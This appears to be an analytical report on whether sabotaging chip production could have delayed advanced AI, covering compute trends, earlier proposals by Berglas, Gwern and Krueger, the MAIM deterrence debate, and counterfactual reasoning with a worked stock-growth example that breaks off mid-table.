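# Could sabotage of the semiconductor supply chain have delayed advanced AI?

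## What does the question mean, and why do chips matter to AI progress?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips that a few firms make in a few places. Since about 2012 people have asked whether interfering with that production could slow the technology down. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* was an early example, and argued that worldwide regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Sabotage here means deliberate damage to or interruption of chip production by a state or a private group. The question is whether sabotage at some past date would have made advanced AI arrive years later than on its baseline, the course AI would have taken without the disruption.

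Sabotage would delay advanced AI only if chip production fell and stayed down, AI developers ended up with less compute (the amount of calculation available for AI, counted in operations or in chips), and that shortage slowed AI progress. Any one of these conditions might not hold. Factories might reopen while stockpiles still cover the gap. If production stays low, AI developers might outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining chips. Developers who do lose compute might make up part of the loss with better algorithms. So even a very large loss of chip output doesn't by itself show that AI would be delayed by years.

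### Why compute matters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. All three require skilled people. The compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million over the 13 years to 2023. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is less than a hundredfold increase over 13 years. Most of the rest came from higher spending, as developers bought or rented more chips and connected them in bigger clusters. AI progress therefore depends on how many chips are produced as well as on the quality of the best chip.

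Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's average error, for example in predicting the next word of a text, falls smoothly as the compute used to train it rises. These laws are less reliable for predicting whether a model can do a particular task. Some advances also come from better algorithms rather than more hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Their design then made later compute more effective. Forecasters therefore often use a measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

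### From a design to a running accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. ASML's *How microchips are made* describes Nvidia as a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs its chips and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes them. The best-known foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan.

The foundry makes the chip in a fab, a factory that builds chips on silicon wafers. The central step is lithography, which prints patterns on the wafer. *Lithography principles*, by the Dutch company ASML, compares a lithography machine to a projector. Light passes through a blueprint of the pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines from ASML,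 and print the coarser layers with older machines. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres. The whole process has hundreds of steps and, according to ASML, takes up to four months from design to mass production.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Separate memory makers produce these stacks. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, the parts sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Finally, a data centre operator installs the accelerators in servers, with networking, power and cooling.

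Every accelerator needs all of these parts, so a shortage of any one of them limits the number of finished units. This has already happened without sabotage. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, reports that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the constraint once packaging capacity had grown. Processor wafers were less of a problem because AI chip designers could outbid the phone and PC makers that use the same advanced production lines. A fall in total chip output therefore might not reduce accelerator output equally. This is less true of shortages in parts that go almost entirely into AI, because there are few other customers to outbid.

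### What developers do with compute

Developers use compute for training, experiments, and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast amount of data. Researchers first run smaller experiments to learn which ideas are worth a full training run. Inference means running the finished model to respond to users' requests.

The training run that produces a released model takes a small part of a developer's research computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are about 23% and 12%. All three have wide error bars. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs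 may account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. Serving users is an additional expense, which Epoch AI estimates from press reports at $1.8 billion for OpenAI in the same year.

This gives a developer short of chips some choice about what to cut. It can serve fewer users to protect research, but it then loses revenue that would have paid for more chips. Or it can cut experiments and keep the big training run. The next model would then appear more or less on time, but the damage would show later because algorithms would have improved less.

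Some developers already work with limited compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close behind OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. This is evidence that ingenuity can substitute for hardware, but it is weaker evidence about a worldwide shortage, because a company behind the frontier can learn from those ahead. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this, including reading publications, picking up rumours and training on a stronger model's output. A worldwide shortage would also affect the leader, which has no one ahead to learn from.

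### The chips already running and the chips still to come

Sabotaging chip production reduces the flow of new accelerators but doesn't affect the installed stock, meaning the accelerators already working in data centres. These keep working whatever happens to the fab that made them. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator probably lasts three to six years.

The industry has grown so fast that most of the stock is new, so a lost year of production would remove much of it, rather than the modest part it would remove if output were steady. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that two years of shipments would account for a large majority of all AI computing power even if chips never wore out. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a stock of 100 grows to 300 in a year, with 200 new units. If production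 halves for the year, the stock ends at 200, a third below the baseline. If production stops, the stock stays at about 100, less whatever wears out. In either case, developers would mostly lose growth in computing power, and they could still do research and train new models with the chips they have.

The loss would also take time to have an effect, because chips are not running as soon as they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of measure). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a cloud company, cited an installation time of three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year. Chips already on their way would therefore keep reaching data centres for a while after a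 fab stopped production.

Leading developers have only part of the world's stock of AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing what people see on social media. In a shortage, a rich developer could outbid some of these users. But the share left to others is shrinking, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Once they have taken most of what remains, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's share was smaller in 2024 than in 2025, which suggests that earlier sabotage would have left it more room to outbid others,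 though the estimates don't go back far enough to determine how much.

### Sabotage and other interruptions

Chip production or supply can also fail because of an accident, war, export controls or an agreement. These are not sabotage as defined here, although a war might well include it. An accident involves no attacker who could strike again or face retaliation. War would disrupt trade, finance and government as well as chip supply, so the effect of losing chips would be hard to isolate.

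Export controls work differently from sabotage, because they restrict who may buy. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. Such controls can leave world output unchanged. For example, China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, until new American restrictions closed that market. Epoch AI found that the four leading American designers of AI chips, whose own demand was rising quickly, took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025. Chinese developers lost access to the memory, but it still went into accelerators, whereas sabotage of production would reduce the supply for everyone.

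Under a negotiated limit, the parties accept a ceiling on chips or training, and the factories stay intact. A party could instead threaten to disable a rival's AI project by force. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines this thesis under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is related to the question here, but it mainly concerns AI projects and the computing facilities that support them, whereas the claim about chip production concerns everyone's supply of future accelerators.

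Each of the other cases still provides evidence about one of the links. Engineers who restart a fab after an earthquake face many of the same jobs as engineers who restart one after an attack, so accidents help us estimate how long production stays down. Export controls show how buyers adapt. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that Chinese firms stocked up on chipmaking equipment ahead of expected restrictions, and they discuss the worry that controls push China to build its own industry. Cases where compute was limited, or where developers lacked the money to buy it, help test whether scarce compute slows AI progress. The main gap in all these cases is the response to a hostile act. Firms and governments that believed they had been attacked would probably spend more on protection and duplicate capacity than they would after a fire, and they would also have to prepare for a possible second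 attempt.

### Which AI, and how the choice changes the delay

In this report, "advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that can do long pieces of skilled work with little human help. One way to measure this ability is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR tracks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

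Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this yardstick to compute. They treat the time horizon, Y, as a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a settling period of some months, A grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E, written λ/β, where λ reflects the return on experimental compute and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the result is:

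growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. A constant ε means that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They tested whether ε is constant on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line with some flattening at the top. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive. The causal claim rests mainly on the assumption that compute, not research labour, determines how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems without needing more chips.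 If such a loop took hold, the equation would no longer be a useful guide.

In the model, a lasting slowdown in compute growth delays hard milestones more than easy ones. Milestones due before the slowdown are not delayed, and those due soon after it begins slip a little. Milestones many doublings away slip further, because most of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also lengthens the delay, because AI systems reach any given task length later at the stricter standard.

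A single interruption followed by recovery produces a different pattern of delays. If production drops once and then grows at its old rate from the lower level, milestones well after the interruption are all delayed by about the same amount. If production instead catches up with the baseline, milestones due in the middle of the shortage are delayed most and distant ones least.

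## Who has proposed delaying AI through its chip supply, and on what grounds?

### Starving AI of hardware

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas (2008) made an early proposal that governments make it illegal to build faster chips. He feared that a program about as good at programming as people are would keep improving itself until it displaced humanity. He saw no way to stop people from writing such a program, because once the field got close, a small team anywhere could finish the job. Powerful new chips are much harder to make, because they take large investments, many kinds of specialists and very complex machinery. His precedent was nuclear fuel, which governments control reasonably well because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to produce, even though a bomb is fairly easy to make once someone has them.

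Berglas hoped that this would delay disaster by a few decades or centuries, but he saw a serious flaw in the plan because existing computers might already be good enough. Desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, a task that uses well over 0.01% of the human brain's volume. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would therefore probably match the whole brain, and he thought engineers could build one very soon. He suggested that, ideally, governments would also destroy old processors and limit new ones to roughly the power of a 1990 desktop, which he considered enough for nearly all useful software.

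This argument is in tension with Berglas's own view that hardware rarely limited AI research at the time, and that the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software. If so, researchers could have kept looking for a program that ran on the machines they had, even under a hardware freeze. He seems to have given up on the freeze later. A note in *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who report that Berglas told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

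### Slowing chips to delay brain emulation

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012, before coming across Berglas's proposal. The essay covers the chip industry in much more detail than the proposal does. Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors and so compute more cheaply. Gwern argues that this trend affects which kinds of software people can create, and that states could slow it by controlling the small number of very large fabs it depends on.

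The aim was to delay brain emulation. Gwern considered two routes to machine intelligence, emulation and building AGI from scratch. Most people who had thought about emulation expected it to be fairly straightforward engineering that needed enormous computing power. Estimates ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending on how much detail of the brain had to be simulated, and supercomputers were expected to reach those levels in about 2019 and 2111. AGI from scratch might need as much computing power, or far less if researchers found algorithms that evolution had not produced. In that case, slower hardware would delay emulation more than AGI, making AGI more likely to come first. Some people would have welcomed that, because they regarded emulated minds as untrustworthy and dangerous.

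Under the essay's assumptions, slower chips might not have delayed AGI built from scratch, so the essay isn't really a plan for delaying the kind of AI that now exists. Its first premise has since become more relevant to AI, because developers built their best systems with rapidly growing amounts of compute. We can't infer from that growth how much of the compute they needed.

The second premise rests on economies of scale. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, and the number fell with each new generation of technology. Fabs have huge fixed costs, and manufacturers make a chip better and more cheaply as they produce more of it. In 2015 TSMC was preparing a plant projected to cost more than $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Even if pressure on big fabs pushed the industry towards smaller ones, Gwern argued,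 the switch would itself raise prices and slow progress because small fabs are so much less efficient.

Gwern also argued that Moore's law holding for some 60 years doesn't show that it is hard to stop, because nobody had seriously tried. Governments had subsidised chip research, and the main chipmaking countries had not been through a major war in that time. This seems right to me, but it only shows that we don't know how hard the trend would be to stop.

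An early reader raised what I think is a better objection. Money spent on a destroyed fab is already gone, so investors will build a new one whenever they expect it to be profitable. Sabotage would have a lasting effect only if it were frequent and damaging enough to lower the return that investors expect. Otherwise the delay would shrink as production caught up. Gwern used hard-drive prices after Thailand's 2011 floods to try to estimate how long the effects of a disruption last. A later section discusses those floods along with other disasters.

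### Why states could act and private groups couldn't

Gwern didn't think private groups could do any of this. After some readers mistook *Slowing Moore's Law* for a call to violence, he rewrote its summary to say at the outset that terrorism would not work. One reason he gives is motivation. Communist movements could offer their followers status and high positions after the revolution, but a group trying to change the timing of AI has nothing comparable to offer. Its members wouldn't even know they had succeeded until AGI arrived, and by then other problems would matter more to them. There was also no obvious pool of recruits. In surveys of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, 17% of respondents picked AI as the threat they feared most and 26% picked pandemics.

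Gwern also declined to argue that slowing chips would be good. It would raise the price of computing, including in poor countries, and slow economic growth, and he pointed out that poverty kills. Nobody can observe the consequences of AGI or emulation in advance, so the case for slowing either one rests on arguments that may well be wrong. That is a strong reason against private violence, because a small group would be imposing those harms on everyone based on its own guess. If many groups each decide alone, the most overconfident one acts, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

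States are different because they have armies, somewhat functional decision-making and an interest in keeping the world as it is. Gwern also thought they could enforce a ban, because a competitive fab is far too big and uses too much power and water to hide. Drug laboratories are easy to hide because they are small and often use century-old methods.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern compared the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He counted only eight nuclear powers 67 years after Hiroshima, although many people at the start of the nuclear age had expected proliferation to be unstoppable. Newcomers mostly built crude bombs, because advanced designs depend on know-how that is hard to learn from documents. Gwern concluded that governments can suppress cutting-edge technology more easily than technology that is decades old.

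Nuclear non-proliferation is only a partial precedent for delaying AI. It held back latecomers while the United States and the Soviet Union kept improving their own weapons, but delaying AI would mean holding back the leaders. Chips also have a vast civilian market, so limiting them would cost ordinary buyers much more than limits on nuclear weapons did.

Gwern also drew on nuclear history to predict, with "~100% confidence", that no one would ever make a conventional military attack on fabs to delay AGI. In the late 1940s the United States was the only nuclear power and expected the Soviet Union to need another five to ten years to build a bomb. Some Americans proposed a preventive strike or an ultimatum, but the government chose an arms race. Gwern thought the case for acting then was clearer than any case for attacking fabs. He also doubted that China would join an agreement to slow chip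 development, since its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international rules.

No attack of this kind is publicly known, so the prediction has held. Its near-certainty is harder to defend, because declining to attack the Soviet Union shows little about what a strong state would do to a weaker one. States have since used force against the nuclear programmes of weaker countries. The prediction also leaves out covert sabotage.

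### How the forecasts turned out

Gwern's forecasts about the chip industry were less accurate. *Slowing Moore's Law* calls it "not impossible" that a leading fab would cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, at some point in the 2020s or 2030s. It puts the cost of a fab at about $2 billion in 2004 and $5 billion in 2010. At that pace, costs double about every four and a half years and would reach $100 billion around 2030. A later addition to the essay puts the cost of TSMC's "1 nm" production, planned for 2028, at more than $32 billion. Costs would then have doubled roughly every seven years since 2010, and would reach $100 billion around 2040 before adjusting for inflation.

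He also suspected that companies would refuse to spend so much because it would be bad business. He cites an industry analyst, Len Jelinek, who predicted that Moore's law would stop driving mass production from 2014 because the tools for the next generations would never earn back their cost. His notes also cite Rupp and Selberherr, who forecast that the slowdown would start between 2015 and 2025, depending on how large a share of world economic output a single fab could absorb.

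Chipmakers have since moved through several more generations, and a dollar has kept buying more computation, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues. Gwern was right that production would stay concentrated, but the surviving companies have kept paying for more expensive plants. This suggests that they would also pay to rebuild after an attack, as long as demand for chips stayed strong.

### Sabotage as a threat between states

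In March 2025, the argument moved from slowing everyone to threatening particular rivals, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

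Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain such a military advantage that its rivals survive only at its mercy. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it finishes, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. A state that knows this has a reason not to race. The resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope states would use the time to agree on inspections.

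They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to check compliance, each side would expect the other to continue in secret.

Unlike Berglas and Gwern, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to protect the chip supply. They mention chip factories only in passing as something a saboteur might interfere with. They compare AI chips to uranium and want states to track them so that terrorists can't get hold of large numbers. They also want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because they consider reliance on Taiwan a weakness. If that effort succeeded, chip production would become harder to interrupt.

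A MAIM attack is meant to stop a dangerous project that is close to success. Shutting down a fab would do little at that point, because the project could carry on with the accelerators it already had.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a powerful state could exploit weak supply chains to cut off top AI chips "for months or years". They give no calculation for this very wide range. Developers might get through a few months on chips already in the pipeline, but a gap of several years would be harder to cover.

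### Would the threat work?

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if its prize is bigger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. Take I = 1 and D = 100. If a first strike works 90% of the time, the prize has to exceed about 12. If it works 10% of the time, the prize has to exceed 910. A reliable second strike therefore makes attacking unattractive, and the more destructive the war, the stronger the effect.

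In a race to AGI, the same model has no second strike. A country that waits is still exposed to a catastrophe that its rival causes, so waiting makes it no safer. On this model, the size of the possible disaster therefore doesn't affect the decision to deploy, and fear of a shared disaster won't stop anyone from racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such comparisons that MAIM relies on preemption, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. A state holds back because it expects its project to fail. This answers the formal objection, but it makes MAIM depend heavily on whether rivals can spot a dangerous project in time and reliably disable it.

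In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would know when to attack a rival's AI project, or that an attack would achieve much. AI improves gradually, without a clear signal like a missile launch, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rivals might not see a hidden or widely dispersed project, or might misjudge how capable it was. After an attack, the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training run elsewhere.

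Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. In it, AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, each generation building the next. They say that most projections give this months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no one seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

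A recursion is a better red line than "AGI", but it would be hard to observe from outside. AI systems can take over research gradually, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to work out how much humans still directed the research in a rival's laboratory. Inspections would help, but they require the cooperation that the threat is meant to secure.

Escalation is the other big worry. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project, and that its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. The United States would then have reason to think a Chinese threat to attack was a bluff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

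Hendrycks and Khoja say, with some justification, that these dangers come from the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, allow inspections and avoid hardening their projects in provocative ways. These measures might well reduce misunderstandings, but states that prepare attacks on each other's projects also create new opportunities for mistakes, particularly if nobody can tell who carried out an attack.

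Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that they don't expect a state to press on in practice. The first point is plausible, but it is an argument that sabotage threats would slow a rival down, not that they would stop one.

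### Dismantling chip production by agreement

Other people want to restrict chips by law. In February 2023 a post titled *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* argued that a halt to all chipmaking would meet enormous resistance from other industries. It proposed restricting only chips that apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once, whose main uses include video games, cryptocurrency mining and AI. Regulators might not be able to clearly separate AI chips from other powerful processors, because designers would have a strong incentive to build chips that fell just within the limits.

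*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips, and calls for a ban on some research. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few private buyers.

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger went further and proposed to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". He was rejecting what he considered a false choice between governments that spy on everyone to keep AI under control and a free-for-all in which terrorists can use it to make weapons. He argued that because AI progress depends on huge investments in hardware, governments could get rid of the advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The main companies are in the United States and allied countries, so closing their operations would be easy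 if those governments wanted to.

Krueger wants this to happen through an international commitment, with ways for countries to check on each other. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might lead other countries to join, and that the United States is the main obstacle. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unregistered chips from people who handed them in, perhaps at well above their price. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry to make sure they weren't starting again in secret.

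Krueger's plan has a similar aim to sabotage, but its buyback would also remove the chips already in use, which sabotage leaves running. The owners of a sabotaged fab have good reason to rebuild, but under the plan their governments would forbid it. A treaty that held could therefore cause a lasting delay, rather than the temporary one an attack might cause. Krueger also hopes that acting early would spare governments worse choices later, such as creeping mass surveillance or a panicked decision to bomb data centres.

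It isn't clear how much he would shut down. He says that if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, AI is the main thing consumers would lose, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in that time. But AI processors are made on the same advanced production lines as phone and PC chips, so closing those lines would disrupt the supply of all of them. If the lines stayed open, much of the ability to make AI chips would remain, and inspectors would have to monitor what each line produced.

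The political objections are older than the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues' case against voluntary moratoria applies here unless the inspections work, and Gwern's doubts about China apply too. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists general objections to slowing AI, including that a campaign would have to convince an impossibly large number of people, that slowing down only puts off disaster by a few years, and that faster progress might be smoother and so safer. Krueger's answer to the first is essentially that countries could do this if they wanted to, which is true but doesn't explain how they would come to want it.

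He does accept that the plan gets weaker with time. As chipmaking knowledge spreads, more chips come into use, and freely available models improve, it becomes harder to be sure that nobody is building something dangerous with hardware the inspectors missed. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise predicts that AI won't always need enormous computing power. Even a treaty that everyone obeyed might therefore need tighter limits as algorithms improved, until it covered computers that people use for ordinary purposes.

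## What would the counterfactual comparison have to include?

Berglas, Gwern and Krueger all expected AI to arrive later if the world made fewer chips. Since no known attack has tested this, any estimate has to compare actual events with a hypothetical history in which sabotage occurred.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under other conditions. David Lewis built a theory of causation on such statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, he thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To choose the alternative world, Lewis proposed keeping the past as it was until just before the event, making the smallest change that brings the event about or prevents it, and letting everything after that follow in the ordinary way.

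Under this rule, someone who imagines an attack on chip production in 2016 can't also assume that people in 2016 knew about ChatGPT. But a government willing to attack chip factories over AI in 2016 would have been far more worried about AI than any real government was, and that worry might have led it to do other things, such as starting a large AI project of its own. Lewis's rule requires us to keep such extra changes small, but we can't remove them entirely.

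### Why "before and after" is the wrong comparison

The statistician Paul Holland put the idea into symbols. In Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to a control c, is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y_t(u) is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and Y_c(u) is the outcome if the same unit gets the control. Nobody can observe both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

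People often get around the problem by comparing before with after. If I flick a switch in a dark room and the light comes on, I conclude that the switch did it. Holland points out that this assumes the room would have stayed dark if I had left the switch alone, and that the earlier darkness didn't change how the lamp responds. The first assumption fails for AI chips because the industry grows so quickly that next year's output would differ greatly from this year's even if nothing unusual happened.

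The epidemiologist Sander Greenland gives a formula for the resulting error. His example in Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, is Kosovo, which lost its autonomy within Yugoslavia in the late 1980s. Someone might estimate the effect on deaths in 1999 by subtracting the death rate of 1988. The true effect is the 1999 rate minus the rate Kosovo would have had in 1999 if it had kept its autonomy. The before-and-after figure is therefore wrong by

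(outcome without the event, at the later date) − (outcome before the event)

This error is small for something that barely changes by itself, but it can be larger than the effect for a stock of chips that triples every year.

Statisticians can also avoid the problem by averaging over many units, as in a drug trial. Holland warns that if the effect varies widely between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit we care about. There is only one world AI industry, so the average effect of fires and earthquakes at chip factories won't necessarily apply to an attack at a particular moment in the history of AI.

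The chip question has one advantage over Kosovo, which is that we live in the history without the disruption. Kosovo did lose its autonomy, so we have to estimate what would have happened if it had kept it. For any milestone AI has already reached, we know the date without sabotage and only have to estimate the date with it. For future milestones, we have to estimate both dates.

### What the comparison has to specify

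Greenland asks for a subject, at least two alternative actions and an outcome measured over a stated time. Here the subject is the world's AI developers and the firms that supply their chips, and the outcome is the date on which AI reaches some milestone. The action is harder to specify, because "the chip supply was sabotaged" could describe many different events.

The answer can depend on what causes the change. Greenland imagines a lifelong heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54, and asks how much longer he would have lived without the cancer. He might have lived decades longer if he had never smoked, but he might have gained little or no time if a new drug had cured the tumour, since his damaged arteries might have killed him soon afterwards. Similarly, an earthquake, a treaty or an attack could each cut AI chip output by 90%, but people would respond differently to each.

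Epidemiologists disagree about how strict this demand should be. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an argument by Hernán and Taubman that even "the effect of obesity on deaths" is too vague to study, because exercise and liposuction might lower a person's weight by the same amount but affect survival differently. The paper objects that this would rule out questions that epidemiologists have long studied with success. A middle position seems fine here. An estimate of delay depends on how much output the world lost, for how long, and whom people blamed, but not on how anyone did the damage.

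The comparison would first have to specify the date of the sabotage, because that determines how many chips are already running, how fast the industry is growing and how far away the AI milestone is. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* describes a model of attacks on computing power in which losing chip production delays AI most when it happens early, before developers have installed most of the compute they need.

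The comparison also has to include the share of AI accelerator output lost, measured against what the industry would have made at that time without the attack, not what it made before the attack. As the opening section explained, a fall in total chip output might affect accelerators much less.

The comparison would also have to specify how production recovers. "Production recovered after two years" could mean that factories made as many chips as before the attack, or as many as they would have been making by then without it. In a growing industry the second amount is much larger, and most of the disagreement over delay comes from this difference.

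The comparison needs a recognisable milestone, such as an AI system achieving a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert a month. It should also specify whether a particular developer or any developer must reach that milestone. An attack might delay the leading developer by two years but the world by only six months, because a competitor that lost fewer chips could reach it first.

Finally, the disrupted history has to include how firms and governments would respond. Firms might bid up the price of the remaining chips or build spare factories elsewhere. Governments might subsidise the rebuilding, guard the sites, retaliate, or take over computing power for a national project. Only responses that the attack causes count as part of its effect. If a government was going to pay for new factories anyway, those factories appear in both histories.

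### Defining delay

With all of this specified, the delay to a milestone M is

delay(M) = (date of M with the disruption) − (date of M in the baseline)

A positive number means AI reaches the milestone later than it would have without the attack. The number can also be zero, if developers had more chips than they needed for that milestone, or negative, if the attack frightens a government into spending far more on AI.

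The dates when advanced AI would arrive with and without sabotage are both uncertain, so the delay should be given as a range. Lewis's later work allows for this uncertainty, because he counts something as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. A claim about sabotage should therefore look something like "probably between six months and two years, with some chance of no delay".

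The length of a delay caused by sabotage can be much less uncertain than the date of a milestone, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard the milestone is, and that is the same with or without sabotage. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone between 2030 and 2040 without sabotage, and between 2032 and 2043 with it. If the milestone turns out to be easy, AI reaches it early in both histories. Matching the early dates with each other (2032 minus 2030) and the late dates with each other (2043 minus 2040) gives a delay of two to three years. Subtracting every date in one range from every date in the other gives anything from eight years early to 13 years late, which is too wide to be useful.

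### A worked example

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 1 unit and triples every year, roughly as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that no chips wear out.

In the baseline, the industry adds 2 units in year one, 6 in year two and 18 in year three, so the stock goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. Now suppose that new supply falls by 90% for two years. The industry adds 0.2 units and then 0.6, and the stock after two years is

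1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 9

What happens next depends on the recovery. If output returns at once to its baseline level, the industry adds the full 18 units in year three:

1.8 + 18 = 19.8 instead of 27

If output instead resumes from where it stopped, the industry adds in year three the 2 units it should have added in year one:

1.8 + 2 = 3.8 instead of 27

To turn these shortfalls into time, we ask how long ago the baseline stock was the same size. Since the baseline triples every year, the lag in years is

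lag = log(baseline stock ÷ disrupted stock) ÷ log 3

For 19.8 units this gives log(27 ÷ 19.8) ÷ log 3, or about 0.3 years. For 3.8 units it gives about 1.8 years.

| End of year | Baseline stock | Stock if output returns to baseline | Lag (years) | Stock if output resumes from where it stopped | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
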